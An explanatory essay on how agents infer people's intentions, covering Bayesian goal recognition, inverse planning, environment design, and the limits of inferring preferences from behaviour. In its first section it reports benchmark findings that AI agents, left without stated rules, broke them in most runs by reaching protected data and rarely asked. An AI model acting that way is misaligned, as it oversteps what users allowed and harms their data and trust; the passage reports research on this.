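# How an agent's access to a person affects what it can infer about their intentions

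## What an intent estimate is, and what counts as access to a person

Anyone who acts on another person's behalf has to work out what that person wants. Nurses do this with their patients, and a language model has to do it when asked to tidy up someone's hard drive. Psychologists study how people do it. Computer scientists have written programs for it since the 1970s, mostly under the names plan recognition and goal recognition. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to get AI systems to do what people want, also depend on it.

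An agent (a person or a machine) may have only a view of someone's back at a kitchen counter, or it may have years of dealings with the person or be able to ask them directly. We can't safely assume that enough observation, or one direct question, would settle what the person wants. Explaining why requires some vocabulary.

Here, intent means what a person is trying to bring about, including conditions they take for granted and do not state. Mirsky, Keren and Geib (2026), in *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, a tutorial for AI researchers, advise against the phrase "intent recognition" because soldiers, philosophers and laypeople mean different things by it. The usage here is close to that of Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) in *How Systems Treat Intent*, a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, which defines intent as the condition that a person's desire or intention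 places on what a system is to bring about. A passing wish and a settled plan can place the same condition on the outcome, and the agent has to get the outcome right.

An intent estimate is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to the outcomes a person may be trying to bring about. Unlike a single best guess, it includes how confident the agent is. This matters because an agent that assigns its best guess a probability of 0.55 has reason to behave differently from one that assigns the same guess 0.99.

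### The request, the goal and what nobody mentions

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests how AI agents handle requirements that users expect them to meet but never state. In one example, a user tells an agent to delete old documents to free up space. The request is to delete the documents, the goal is to free up space, and the standing conditions are that files from active projects and files without a backup should be kept. An agent that deletes the largest old files first would carry out the request and achieve the goal, but it might destroy work that nobody can replace.

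Askell and Carlsmith draw the same distinctions in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, using the terms "immediate desires", "final goals" and "background desiderata". A user who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from, so the immediate desire is a little broader than the literal request. A user who wants one bug fixed probably has working code as the final goal, so the model should point out other bugs it notices. The same user probably has a background desideratum that the program not be rewritten in another language. Askell and Carlsmith note that users might not mention such preferences even when asked to spell out their final goals.

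An estimate can be about any of these levels, and an agent can estimate one level well and another badly. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest numbers. The researchers ran five language models on 48 computer tasks, each model inside four different harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and gives it tools), for 20,160 runs in all. Every task had a version with everything stated and versions with something vague or missing. With everything stated, the agents completed the task in 77.0% of runs and kept to its rules in 98.7%. When the researchers left out the rules, such as which data the agent might open, but still scored against them, completion was 77.5% but compliance fell to 4.7%, and no run both completed the task and kept to the rules. When they left out the goal instead, completion dropped to 13.8% while compliance held at 92.5%, no doubt partly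 because an agent that stalls has fewer chances to break a rule.

The 4.7% needs careful interpretation because the test environments contained tools that reached protected information, so an agent could easily break a rule it had never heard of. Perhaps a careful human would have broken some of these rules too. But the agents rarely asked, and although they had an adequate estimate of what the user wanted done, they had almost no estimate of what the user wanted them to leave alone.

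Sirdeshmukh and Wetter partly addressed that worry by choosing scenarios in which an agent could discover the unstated requirement by looking around. The best of the 16 models they tried in early 2026 satisfied every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. But they kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, so the figure reflects performance on hard cases and is weak evidence of how often ordinary requests go wrong.

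Ram and colleagues divide the details missing from a request into those the person does not care about, those the person has an answer to but has not conveyed, and those the person has yet to settle. If Ana asks for "a mug" and any mug will do, the agent has nothing to estimate. If she has the blue one in mind, the agent has a fact to find out. If she would form a preference only on seeing the mugs side by side, that preference does not exist yet, and the agent cannot discover it by studying her past.

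### The rule for turning evidence into an estimate

Most formal work on the subject uses some version of Bayes' theorem:

P(goal | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | goal, person, situation) × P(goal)

The left-hand side is the estimate of how probable each goal is, given what the agent has seen or heard. The middle factor, the likelihood, is how probable that evidence would be if this person, in this situation, had that goal. The last factor, the prior, is how probable the goal was before the evidence arrived. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The agent computes the product for every goal on its list, then divides each product by their total so the results add up to 1.

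The likelihood depends on the person and the situation because an action means little without them. Reaching for a jug is weak evidence of any goal if every other container is in the dishwasher, or if this person uses a jug for everything. Liu (2017), investigating whether infants reason this way, applies the same rule to rewards and costs instead of goals, so an observer infers from someone's choices what they value and how costly they find effort. The approach gets its usual name, inverse planning, from Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009), *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*. It infers a goal from the actions a person planned to reach it, which requires some model of how people plan.

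Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, built a recogniser on pure logic, with no prior. In his toy world, people go hiking, hunt, rob banks or cash cheques, and both hunters and robbers begin by getting a gun. From the fact that someone has got a gun, the program can conclude only that they are hunting or robbing a bank, not which is likelier. Kautz conceded that a major strength of the probabilistic approach is its ability to treat some plans as likelier than others from the start.

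When the person in Kautz's example then goes to a bank, his program infers a robbery, because it assumes that a single plan explains all of the person's actions unless it has reason to think otherwise. If robbery is ruled out, it infers two plans instead, going hunting and cashing a cheque. The preference for one plan over two looks a lot like an unstated prior, and not an obviously good one, since people often run errands on the way to other things.

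An agent that estimates probabilities can still only divide its belief among the goals on its list. Freedman and Zilberstein, in *A Unifying Perspective of Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition*, point out that even an algorithm that returns a full set of probabilities only compares the candidate goals with one another, and that it is hard to define the case where the right answer is missing. If the agent has considered only tea and plants, it will split all its confidence between them even when Ana is filling the jug for a bunch of tulips.

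### What counts as access

Access is how an agent gets evidence about a person, whether by watching them, being shown something, sharing a past with them, or asking them. The answers to three questions describe an agent's access in a given case.

Access also depends on whether the person knows of the observer and wants to be understood. *Beyond question answering* (Cohen, Perrault and Allen, 1982; first circulated in 1981) started from the observation that people who put questions to a computer expect it to respond to goals and plans they have not stated. Kautz credits the 1981 version with two terms that researchers still use, intended recognition, where the observer can assume that the person is arranging their actions to make their intentions clear, and keyhole recognition, where it cannot. Mirsky and colleagues describe the keyhole case as one where the person is unaware of the recognition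 or indifferent to it. They also list a later addition to the literature, adversarial recognition, where the person is hostile to being recognized and may try to hide the goal.

The likelihood differs between these cases. Suppose Ana holds up an empty jug towards a friend across the kitchen and tilts it. This gesture would be improbable if she were trying to water a fern, or had any goal other than telling the friend something, so the friend can infer a lot from it. Someone watching through a keyhole would merely find the same movement odd. If Ana wanted to mislead a watcher, she would choose the movements that best fitted the wrong goal, and a watcher who treated her as a keyhole subject would become more confident in that goal with each one.

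Shared history means past dealings that the agent and the person both took part in and can both draw on. It improves both the prior, since the agent knows the person's habits, and the likelihood, since it knows how they go about things. A file of records about someone can supply some of the same facts. But the person may not know what the file contains, and so can't rely on it when they speak, as they could when asking a friend for "the usual". An agent may also fail to use the history it has. *π-Bench* (2026), a test of AI personal assistants over long stretches of work, lists among its common failures agents that treat the current message as self-contained when the task depends on earlier sessions.

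Access also depends on whether the agent may ask the person questions. Mirsky and colleagues include in the description of any recognition problem whether the recogniser can interact with the person or affect their behaviour. Freedman and Zilberstein count a direct query as a way of making an observation, alongside sensor readings and reports of actions. An answer is therefore evidence, and the agent applies the same rule to it as to a glimpse of a jug, using a likelihood that is never quite 1. Getting evidence by asking someone questions is called elicitation, and it takes at least some of the person's time and attention.

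These questions are separate. A stranger may be free to ask a person what they intend, while an old friend who sees them through a café window may have no chance to speak to them. A husband who has played cards with his wife for thirty years knows her well, but she is still hiding her hand from him.

### Ana's jug

Ana walks into her kitchen and takes a jug from a cupboard. A household robot could help her make tea or water the plants. Before she took the jug, the robot assigned a probability of 0.6 to tea and 0.4 to plants, roughly the same probabilities it would assign for anyone who came in at that hour. The chance that she would fetch the jug is 0.8 if she is going to water the plants, but only 0.2 if she wants tea, because someone making tea usually goes for the kettle first.

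The product is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for tea and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for plants, for a total of 0.44. Dividing each product by the total gives 0.27 for tea and 0.73 for plants, so a single action has reversed the ranking.

A robot that has lived with Ana for a year knows that she waters her plants only on Sundays, and today is Tuesday. It starts with priors of 0.05 for plants (she may have forgotten on Sunday, or bought a fern that needs more water) and 0.95 for tea. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.19 for tea and 0.04 for plants, so the probability of tea is 0.83. The two robots saw the same action and agree about how strongly a jug points to watering, but they reach opposite conclusions because they started from different priors.

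Suppose both robots may ask Ana, and she says "tea". Assume such answers are right 95% of the time, since people mishear, reply absent-mindedly, or change their minds. The chance of hearing "tea" is then 0.95 if she wants tea and 0.05 if she is about to water. For the robot without the history, the products become 0.12 × 0.95 = 0.114 and 0.32 × 0.05 = 0.016, so the probability that she wants tea is 0.88. For the robot with the history, they become 0.1805 and 0.002, so the probability is 0.99.

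| Probability that Ana wants tea | Robot without the history | Robot with the history |
|---|---|---|
| Before she moves | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| After she takes the jug | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| After she also says "tea" | 0.88 | 0.99 |

The relative weights are easier to compare as odds. Taking the jug divides the odds on tea by four for any observer, and Ana's answer multiplies them by 19. Knowing about Sundays raises the starting odds from 3 to 2 to 19 to 1, a factor of nearly 13, so in this kitchen one fact from a shared past shifts the odds almost as much as a direct answer. With other numbers, the channels would rank differently. The arithmetic also assumes that the errors in Ana's answers have nothing to do with the jug. That assumption would fail if, for example, the robot misread what she was doing and asked a question that led her to say "tea".

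Even after a direct answer, the robot without the history has a one in eight chance of being wrong, compared with about one in ninety for the robot that has the history.

### Being right, and being right about enough

Reliability is how often an estimate is right, and whether the agent's confidence matches that rate. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.73 should be right in about 73 of every 100 such cases, but the result depends heavily on which cases are counted. The first robot's 0.73 could match the true rate across all the kitchens it might visit and still do badly in Ana's. If the second robot's numbers are correct, she is on her way to the plants only 17% of the times she fetches the jug on a Tuesday.

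An agent can also easily get a good record by never ruling anything out. Freedman and Zilberstein describe two measures that together reveal this. Quality is how often the group of most probable hypotheses contains the true one, and spread is how many hypotheses are in that group. A useful recogniser has high quality and low spread.

The scope of an intent estimate is the range of questions about a person's aims that it can answer beyond the evidence it was based on. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, showed how a model that infers a person's goal can also predict what they will do in a new situation or when their constraints change. If a robot has inferred that Ana wants tea, it can expect her to look for a saucepan if the kettle is broken. A robot that had only learned that jugs go with watering cans would have no basis for that prediction.

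An intent estimate can be highly reliable but narrow in scope. The calculation that gave the robot 0.99 did not cover whether the tea is for Ana or a neighbour, whether she would welcome help or rather do it herself, or whether the good Darjeeling is off limits. Raising 0.99 to 0.999 would not answer those questions. Ana's sister, by contrast, could guess at all of them, and at what Ana would want saved first in a flood, but a fair number of her guesses would be wrong.

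### An AI that is trying to help

On the podcast AXRP (2021), alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined "intent alignment" as meaning that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". A system can meet this definition and still be mistaken about what the person wants. For example, Ana's first robot might take its 0.73 at face value and stir plant food into the jug. It would still be aligned in Christiano's sense, even though the plant food would end up in Ana's tea.

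Such mistakes matter more as people give AI systems longer jobs with fewer instructions, because more of what the system does then depends on its own estimate of what they want, including their standing conditions. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to look for the most plausible reading of a request, to avoid piling up assumptions about what the user "really" wants, and to ask when the ambiguity is genuine. Whether the ambiguity is genuine depends on the access the system has had, and the harm a mistake would do determines whether it is worth asking about. The first robot ought to ask, because its estimate for plants is only 0.73 and the plant food is already open. The second robot's estimate for tea is 0.83 and it risks nothing worse than some unwanted hot water, so it can boil the kettle without asking.

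## Watching someone who is not trying to be understood

In the kitchen example, both robots already knew how likely Ana was to fetch a jug for tea (0.2) and for watering the plants (0.8). A real observer has to work out such probabilities, and in keyhole recognition it does so without help from the person. *What's the Context?* (Masters and Vered, 2021), a survey of the assumptions behind goal recognition programs, lists this lack of help as the default assumption unless researchers specify otherwise.

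Most methods start from the idea that people usually, though not always, do what serves their goals. The observer lists the goals the person might have and gives each a prior. For every goal, it works out the value of each action open to the person, meaning how well things would go if they took that action and then carried on towards the goal. For errands, the value is usually minus the remaining cost, in steps or effort. The noisily rational model, also known as Boltzmann rationality, turns these values into likelihoods:

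P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

Bayes' theorem then turns the likelihoods into an estimate, which serves as the prior when the person next does something.

The number β sets how closely the person sticks to the best action. Suppose a step to the left would leave Ana four steps from the kettle and a step to the right would leave her six. If β is 0, she is equally likely to go either way whatever she wants, so the observer learns nothing. If she wants the kettle and β is 1, she is about seven times as likely to step left as right, and if β is 3, she is about 400 times as likely. A high β makes every step strong evidence of what she wants, but it makes a detour nearly impossible to explain. Baker and colleagues note that high values fit direct paths very well and erratic ones very badly, while low values fit most paths moderately well.

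### Two plans for each goal

Computing a value for every action in every situation takes a lot of work, and the observer may have missed some of what the person did. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, get around both problems with ordinary planning software, which finds a cheap way to reach a given goal from a given starting point. They run it twice for each candidate goal. The first run looks for the cheapest plan that includes everything the observer saw, in the same order. The second looks for the cheapest plan that does not. Subtracting the second cost from the first gives Δ, the extra price the person would be paying to act as they did if that were their goal:

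P(observations | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

When Δ is 0, the likelihood is 0.5. When Δ is positive, the person has put in more effort than the goal required, and the likelihood falls. When Δ is negative, reaching the goal without the observed actions would have taken extra effort, so those actions are likely given the goal.

Put Ana at the edge of a tiled floor where each move to a neighbouring tile costs 1 and she can't move diagonally. The kettle is three tiles ahead and two to the left. The watering can is three tiles ahead and two to the right, so she is five moves from either. She walks two tiles ahead and then turns left. With equal priors and β at 1, the estimate develops like this:

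| What the observer has seen | Δ for the kettle | Δ for the watering can | Probability of the kettle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Two steps ahead | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Two ahead, one left | 0 | 2 | 0.81 |
| Two ahead, two left | 0 | 4 | 0.97 |

The first two steps don't change the estimate, because they lie on a shortest route to either object and in both cases she could have skipped them without adding moves. The turn adds no moves if she wants the kettle, but if she wants the watering can, it increases her total from five moves to seven. The same turn would raise the probability of the kettle to only 0.65 with β at 0.5, and to 0.97 with β at 2.

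Suppose there is also a fridge four tiles straight ahead, and it starts out as likely a goal as the others. Ana's first step forward makes it the most likely goal, with a probability of 0.47 against 0.27 for each of the others, because someone heading for the fridge would lose two moves by going any other way. She may still be on a perfectly efficient route to the kettle. Ramírez and Geffner consider this result reasonable, and it is, but it means an observer can misread someone for a while even if that person does nothing odd.

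A drawback of their method is that it compares only the optimal plan of each kind and ignores how many such plans there are. Only two of the ten shortest routes to the kettle begin with two steps ahead and one to the left, yet the formula gives those three steps a likelihood of 0.5.

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six sets of problems, including hackers attacking servers, students moving around a campus, and people preparing a meal. The average number of candidate goals per problem ranged from 2 to 20 across the sets. When the observer saw half of the actions and the software found the most efficient plans, the true goal was always among the top-ranked ones. With a tenth of the actions, it was among them in 75% to 100% of problems, depending on the set. In a puzzle where the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, though, a tenth of the actions left an average of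 six words tied for first place. All the observed actions came from computer-generated plans, and in four of the six sets those plans were perfectly efficient, so the figures show how reliable the method is when its assumptions about the person hold.

### Dots in a maze

To test whether people infer goals this way, Baker and colleagues showed 16 volunteers short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked places. They told the volunteers that the dots were intelligent aliens, each with a destination. The animation stopped partway, and the volunteers rated how likely each place was to be the destination.

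Every maze contained a wall, and in some mazes the wall had a gap. When a dot went around a wall with a gap, viewers rated the destination just beyond the gap as less likely, since a dot going there would have taken the shortcut. When the dot took the same path around a solid wall, they still considered that destination possible. The viewers were drawing conclusions from a route the dot had not taken, as someone comparing possible plans would.

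In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of each path and judged which destination the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched up to four complete trips by the same alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The researchers compared the average judgments with three inverse planning models, which differed in what could count as a goal, and with a rule of thumb based only on the latest move. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

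| Model | Goal now | Goal earlier | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed destination | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Destination may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because most dots headed fairly directly for their destination. It did worse on paths where the latest moves fitted two destinations equally well but an earlier detour favoured one of them. No model did best throughout. The model that let destinations change did well until it had to predict a new trip, when it predicted further arbitrary changes of destination. Viewers who had seen an alien pass through the same out-of-the-way spot from several starting points concluded that it meant to go there, and only the model that included stops along the way matched their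 judgments.

The value of β that best matched the viewers was 2 in the first experiment and 0.5 in the second. The researchers had told the second group that scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go, and suspect this led people to expect more erratic behaviour, though the second task was also harder.

These correlations are impressive, and they are good evidence that people do something like inverse planning in a simple maze when they know they are watching something with a goal. But they only compare the model with viewers' judgments. They don't compare either one with the destinations the researchers had chosen for the dots, so they don't show how often people are right, in a maze or a kitchen.

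### Reading an empty room

Sometimes the observer arrives after the person has gone. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that the room is then evidence of what the person wants, because people arrange the places they live in to suit themselves. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a door and forgets to mention the vase standing in its path. The vase is intact even though Alice has been walking around the room, and she would probably have broken it by now if she didn't care about it.

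Their algorithm looks for Alice's reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much she wants them. For each candidate rule, it considers every history that could have ended with the room as it is, and adds up their probabilities under the noisily rational model:

P(room | reward function) = sum of P(history | reward function) over all histories that end in this room

It then picks the reward function that makes the state of the room most probable, after allowing for a prior. Suppose that someone indifferent to the vase would knock it over on one crossing in ten. After one crossing, an intact vase is weak evidence that the person cares about it, since an indifferent person would leave it standing 90% of the time. The evidence is much stronger after 30 crossings, when the chance that an indifferent person would have left it standing is only 4%.

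Shah and colleagues built five small grid worlds in which the robot's instructions left something out. They compared a robot running their algorithm with three others: one that followed the instructions literally, one that also avoided changing anything, and one that avoided making any situation harder to reach. In the first world, the literal robot broke a vase and the other three spared it. In a second, a toy train ran around a track, and the robot that avoided change broke the train to stop it moving. Their robot left the train alone. In a third, their robot had no instructions at all, and it inferred from two apples in a basket near some trees that Alice wanted apples picked. In a fourth, it inferred from a missing battery and a running train that it should put in the remaining battery when the first ran down. None of the other three robots picked the apples, or replaced the battery when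 the instructions did not mention the train.

Watching someone walk to a door is evidence about their errand, but the state of the room is also evidence about conditions that people always want met and leave out of their requests. The room is evidence only about things the person had a chance to spoil. In the fifth world, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so its survival was no evidence that she wanted it intact. The robot walked straight through it, while the two cautious robots went around. The same robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she might have broken the vase.

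What the algorithm infers also depends on how long it assumes Alice has been there. If it overestimates the time, it still learns what to leave alone, but it infers that someone with only two apples after 100 steps doesn't care much for apples. It also misses anything people want but did not bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air, which people need but which is there in spite of what they do.

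The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept. The robot had an exact model of its world, and they chose by hand which features it could have preferences about. An untidy kitchen would be harder, since a cup on the floor may be there because Ana wants it there or because the cat knocked it down. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) later included the idea in a general scheme for learning rewards. It treats the state of the room as if the person had chosen it from all the states the room could have been in, so the same formula for noisily rational choice covers rooms, demonstrations, and explicit rewards and punishments.

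### What the observer takes for granted

Masters and Vered count 20 assumptions that researchers make in this field, often without stating them. Several concern the person, including that they act efficiently and measure efficiency as the observer does. An earlier version of Ramírez and Geffner's method required perfect efficiency. Given a path that wandered slightly on its way to one of six goals, it would have ruled out all six. The later version ranked the goals and had identified the right one by the eleventh step. But that tolerance is little help if the person is efficient by a different measure. If someone takes a longer route to avoid a neighbour's dog, an observer who measures only distance may conclude that they were going somewhere else.

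The observer and the person may also have different beliefs. If Ana opens the cupboard where the tea used to be, an observer who knows that it now holds vases will conclude that she wants a vase. One remedy is to estimate beliefs along with goals, as *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) does for people with false beliefs or systematic biases. However, a few actions often fit several combinations of preference and error. The next section explains a proof that more watching does not always reveal which combination is correct.

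Observers also assume by default that the person has one goal and keeps it. An observer that relies on this will keep counting old evidence after the person has changed their mind, which is why the fixed-destination model did so badly in the second maze experiment. Masters and Vered note that Baker and his colleagues studied changing goals in 2005 and that few others had done so by 2021. They also suggest work on goals that are not on the observer's list, like Ana's tulips. Many programs also give all goals equal priors, which would prevent the observer from using what the second robot knew about Ana and Sundays.

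The observing program usually treats its sensor readings as accurate, too. Masters and Vered complain that researchers use "noise" both for inefficient behaviour that really happened and for sightings of things that never did. A program that copes with inefficient behaviour may fail badly with false sightings. If the camera mistakes a vase for the jug, the program will look for a plan that needs a jug. Most programs also assume that the person is alone, so they would not account for Ana taking a detour around the table because her brother is standing in front of the sink.

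Finally, the observer assumes that the person is not trying to help or fool it. Someone who wants to mislead the observer can exploit this assumption if the observer never questions it.

### Arranging for a revealing move

An observer that can't ask questions may still be able to change the situation. Goal recognition design, which Masters and Vered trace to work by Keren, Gal and Karpas in 2014, looks for changes to an environment that make people reveal their goals as early as possible. On Ana's tiled floor, a single stool on the tile directly ahead of her can do this. Both objects are still five moves away, but she now has to step left or right at once. If she steps left, Δ is −2 for the kettle and 2 for the watering can, and the probability that the kettle is her goal rises from 0.50 to 0.88 on her first move. Without the stool, it took three moves to reach 0.81.

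Early work on the subject assumed that people take the most efficient route. Later papers relaxed that assumption and allowed for actions the observer can't see and actions with uncertain results. All of this work changes the setting before the person acts.

A robot can also act to make a person's goal clearer during a task. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) built robots that look for "critical decision points", moments when people with different goals would act differently next. At each turn, the robot looks a few moves ahead and weighs how much the person's next choice would reveal against progress on the task.

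In their cooking task, a person and a robot take turns preparing one of 30 dishes, and only the person knows which. The robot does jobs that many recipes share, such as collecting water, and leaves the person the choices that differ between recipes. If the dish could be a salad or a stew, the robot fetches the remaining shared ingredients and puts nothing in the bowl or the pan, so the person shows which dish it is by where they put the kale.

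The comparison closest to passive watching was Bayesian Delegation, an existing method that updates its estimate of the person's goal from their actions and helps with whichever goal looks most likely. It doesn't try to prompt choices that would reveal the goal. In simulation, a dish took an average of 18.7 steps when no steps were wasted. The steering robot's team needed 0.70 more steps than that, and the Bayesian Delegation team needed 11.0 more. The steering robot also identified the dish sooner. It typically first guessed correctly in the first third of the task and made its last wrong guess around the middle.

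The gap in extra steps probably overstates the gain in inference, because a robot that acts on its best guess from the start adds steps with each early mistake, while one that begins by fetching water is unlikely to get in the way. Ghose and colleagues tested the method's two parts separately. A robot that only did widely useful jobs guessed the dish well but wasted steps, and one that only sought informative moments wasted fewer steps but guessed poorly. The full method beat both on every measure.

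They also ran a game of hide-and-seek in which a robot had to work out which of several routes a hider was following. The passive version explored at random and updated its estimate whenever it saw the hider. The steering robot showed itself to make the hider swerve, then dropped out of sight and watched where the hider went next. The steering robot was faster in all four simulated environments. In a real laboratory, it caught the hider in 27 time steps on average. Compared with the steering robot, the passive version took 39 more steps, and a third robot, which simply chased the hider, took 24 more.

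The people in these experiments were either simulated or one of the researchers. In the two cooking trials with a physical robot, the steering method added one and three extra steps, while Bayesian Delegation added ten each time, but two trials are only a demonstration. The robots had a complete list of goals and the ways to pursue each one, and Ghose and colleagues assumed that the person made no mistakes and never changed the goal. Steering makes that assumption more important because it concentrates the evidence in a few choices. If a real cook absent-mindedly put the kale in the wrong container when the robot was waiting for that choice, the slip would distort the robot's estimate more than at almost any other moment.

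## Why watching alone cannot settle what someone wants

The methods for keyhole recognition all assume a fixed model of how people plan, such as the noisily rational model. Without such a model, an observer cannot treat Ana's movements as evidence of her goal. An observer who doesn't know how she plans must infer both her planning and her goal, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of watching will separate the two.

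### Two unknowns, one kind of evidence

Their argument divides a person into a reward function and a planner, the process, rational or not, that turns the person's reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. What comes out is a policy, a complete list of what the person would do in every situation:

planner(reward function) = policy

To give the observer the best possible chance, Armstrong and Mindermann assume it already knows Ana's whole policy. It can predict everything she will do, even in situations that have never come up, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. It still has to work out which planner and reward function produced the policy.

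Any reward function could have produced the behaviour we see, given a suitable planner to turn it into actions. Suppose Ana wants, above all else, to be rained on. A planner that outputs her policy regardless of the reward function it receives would still produce exactly what we see her do, and it would do the same for any other wish. A goal is identifiable if unlimited evidence of a given kind would single it out from its rivals, so without an assumption about the planner, no goal is identifiable from behaviour.

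Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, doesn't rule out a planner that ignores its input and always outputs Ana's policy. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function gives Ana's policy, so no pair that fits her can have a program much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The planner that ignores its input, paired with a reward function of zero everywhere, contains her policy and almost nothing else, so this pair is about as simple as an explanation of her can be.

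They also argue, without proving it, that any pair we would accept as a fair account of Ana is more complicated than that. Psychologists have found that the last digits of a person's social security number, though irrelevant, affect how much that person will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Ana's policy already contains what she would pay for chocolate, but not the judgement that she would be paying too much, or by how much. People disagree about such judgements across cultures, and sometimes with their own earlier opinions, so the extra information has to come from somewhere other than her behaviour.

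This step matters because explanations that are "about as simple" can still differ somewhat in length. Under the usual prior based on program length, each extra bit halves the probability, so a gap of 20 bits means odds of about a million to one. Physicists explain a long history of events with a few laws and a starting state, which together are far shorter than the history. If Ana's real planner and reward function were similarly the shortest description of her behaviour, Occam's razor might favour them over the cheat. But an explanation that reverses everything she wants would still be hard to rule out by simplicity.

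### Three explanations of a cup of tea

Each morning Ana can make tea or coffee, and she always makes tea. Here are three pairs that fit.

| Explanation | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How she chooses | She makes | A robot serving her should make |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward R, rational planner | 1 | −1 | Highest value | Tea | Tea |
| Reward −R, planner that seeks the worst outcome | −1 | 1 | Lowest value | Tea | Coffee |
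| No reward, fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Tea, whatever the values | Tea | Either |

All three explanations give tea a probability of 1 every morning, so the likelihoods in Bayes' theorem are equal and the evidence doesn't change the odds. A robot that starts at 99 to 1 in favour of the first explanation over the second will still be at 99 to 1 after a thousand breakfasts. It would probably be right to serve tea, but all of its confidence in the first explanation would come from its prior.

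The robot also cannot protect itself by playing safe. If it serves tea to an Ana who hates tea, it scores 2 points less than it could have, the worst possible result. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1 point whatever her tastes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Everitt and colleagues that whatever an agent does in complete ignorance of the reward function, it loses at least half of the maximum for some reward function.

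The reversal also works for people who plan badly. Suppose Ana likes tea but is forgetful, and some mornings she makes coffee because that tin is nearer. If we add a first step to her real planner that multiplies any reward function by −1, and then give it the negative of her real reward function, the two reversals cancel. The new planner produces exactly the same behaviour, including the mornings when she makes coffee by mistake. Occam's razor is little help in choosing between the two accounts, because a reversal takes very little code.

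### Moving the kettle

Researchers already knew that a person's behaviour is not enough to fully identify their reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer reward functions from behaviour, mostly deals with milder forms of this ambiguity.

Ana walks into the kitchen every morning and drinks tea there. She may like tea, or she may like the kitchen and drink whatever is in it. If someone moves the kettle and the tea to the living room and she follows them, tea is the better explanation. Seeing a person in more environments often helps in this way, provided the observer can assume that the person is pursuing what they like.

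Some of this ambiguity is harder to see. Attach any score Φ to each situation Ana could be in, and change her reward function like this:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Here γ is the discount, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Along any course of action, the added terms cancel except for the score of the situation she started in, so they never affect which course is best. Leaving the discount aside, this is like giving her five points for entering the kitchen and taking them back when she leaves. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that includes economists' work on the same problem, Rawat and Rust (2026) explain that two such reward functions can still predict different behaviour once actions have different consequences. They cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that behaviour in two sufficiently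 different environments can determine the rewards up to a constant added to all of them, which doesn't change what anyone should do.

That proof assumes the planner is known. In the tea example, Ana would follow the kettle to the living room whether she loves tea or hates it and always seeks the worst outcome. Moving the kettle also can't rule out the habit in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because that habit is her entire policy and already includes what she does when the kettle has moved. It might rule out an everyday habit, since someone on autopilot would still walk into the kitchen. Watching her in every possible environment would only give an observer her full policy, which the argument assumes it has from the start.

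Looking inside a person's head may reveal more about what they want than watching them does. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice at a poker table with a very strong hand, facing a confident Bob. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out that he probably has the weaker cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. In this hand the two reward functions are opposites. Someone who could read the program in Alice's head might see whether it calculates from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when she expects to win or to lose. But they would need to know that a variable named "probability of winning" really represents that probability, and the variables in a human brain have no labels.

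### Someone has to say which parts are mistakes

Christiano, whose definition of intent alignment was given earlier, reached a similar conclusion without the theorem. In what he called the easy goal inference problem, you have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable account of what that person wants, even an approximate one. He thought the problem was wide open.

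Inferring what someone wants from their behaviour stays hard even when prediction improves. A perfectly accurate model of Ana would let a robot do what she does, including her mistakes. To serve her better than she serves herself, the robot must know which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to correct. That depends on its model of her mistakes, so the error model is, in Christiano's words, "the main affair". Ordinary machine learning can't supply an error model because it scores models by how well they predict, and a model in which Ana's third biscuit is a lapse makes the same prediction as one in which it is a treat.

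Christiano makes an exception for narrow domains where people behave almost rationally and a simple account of their errors is nearly right. His example is driving from one place to another, where few people have mixed feelings about wanting to arrive. The example has held up well. Rawat and Rust describe a project that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Christiano doubted that the same approach would work for designing a city or running a company.

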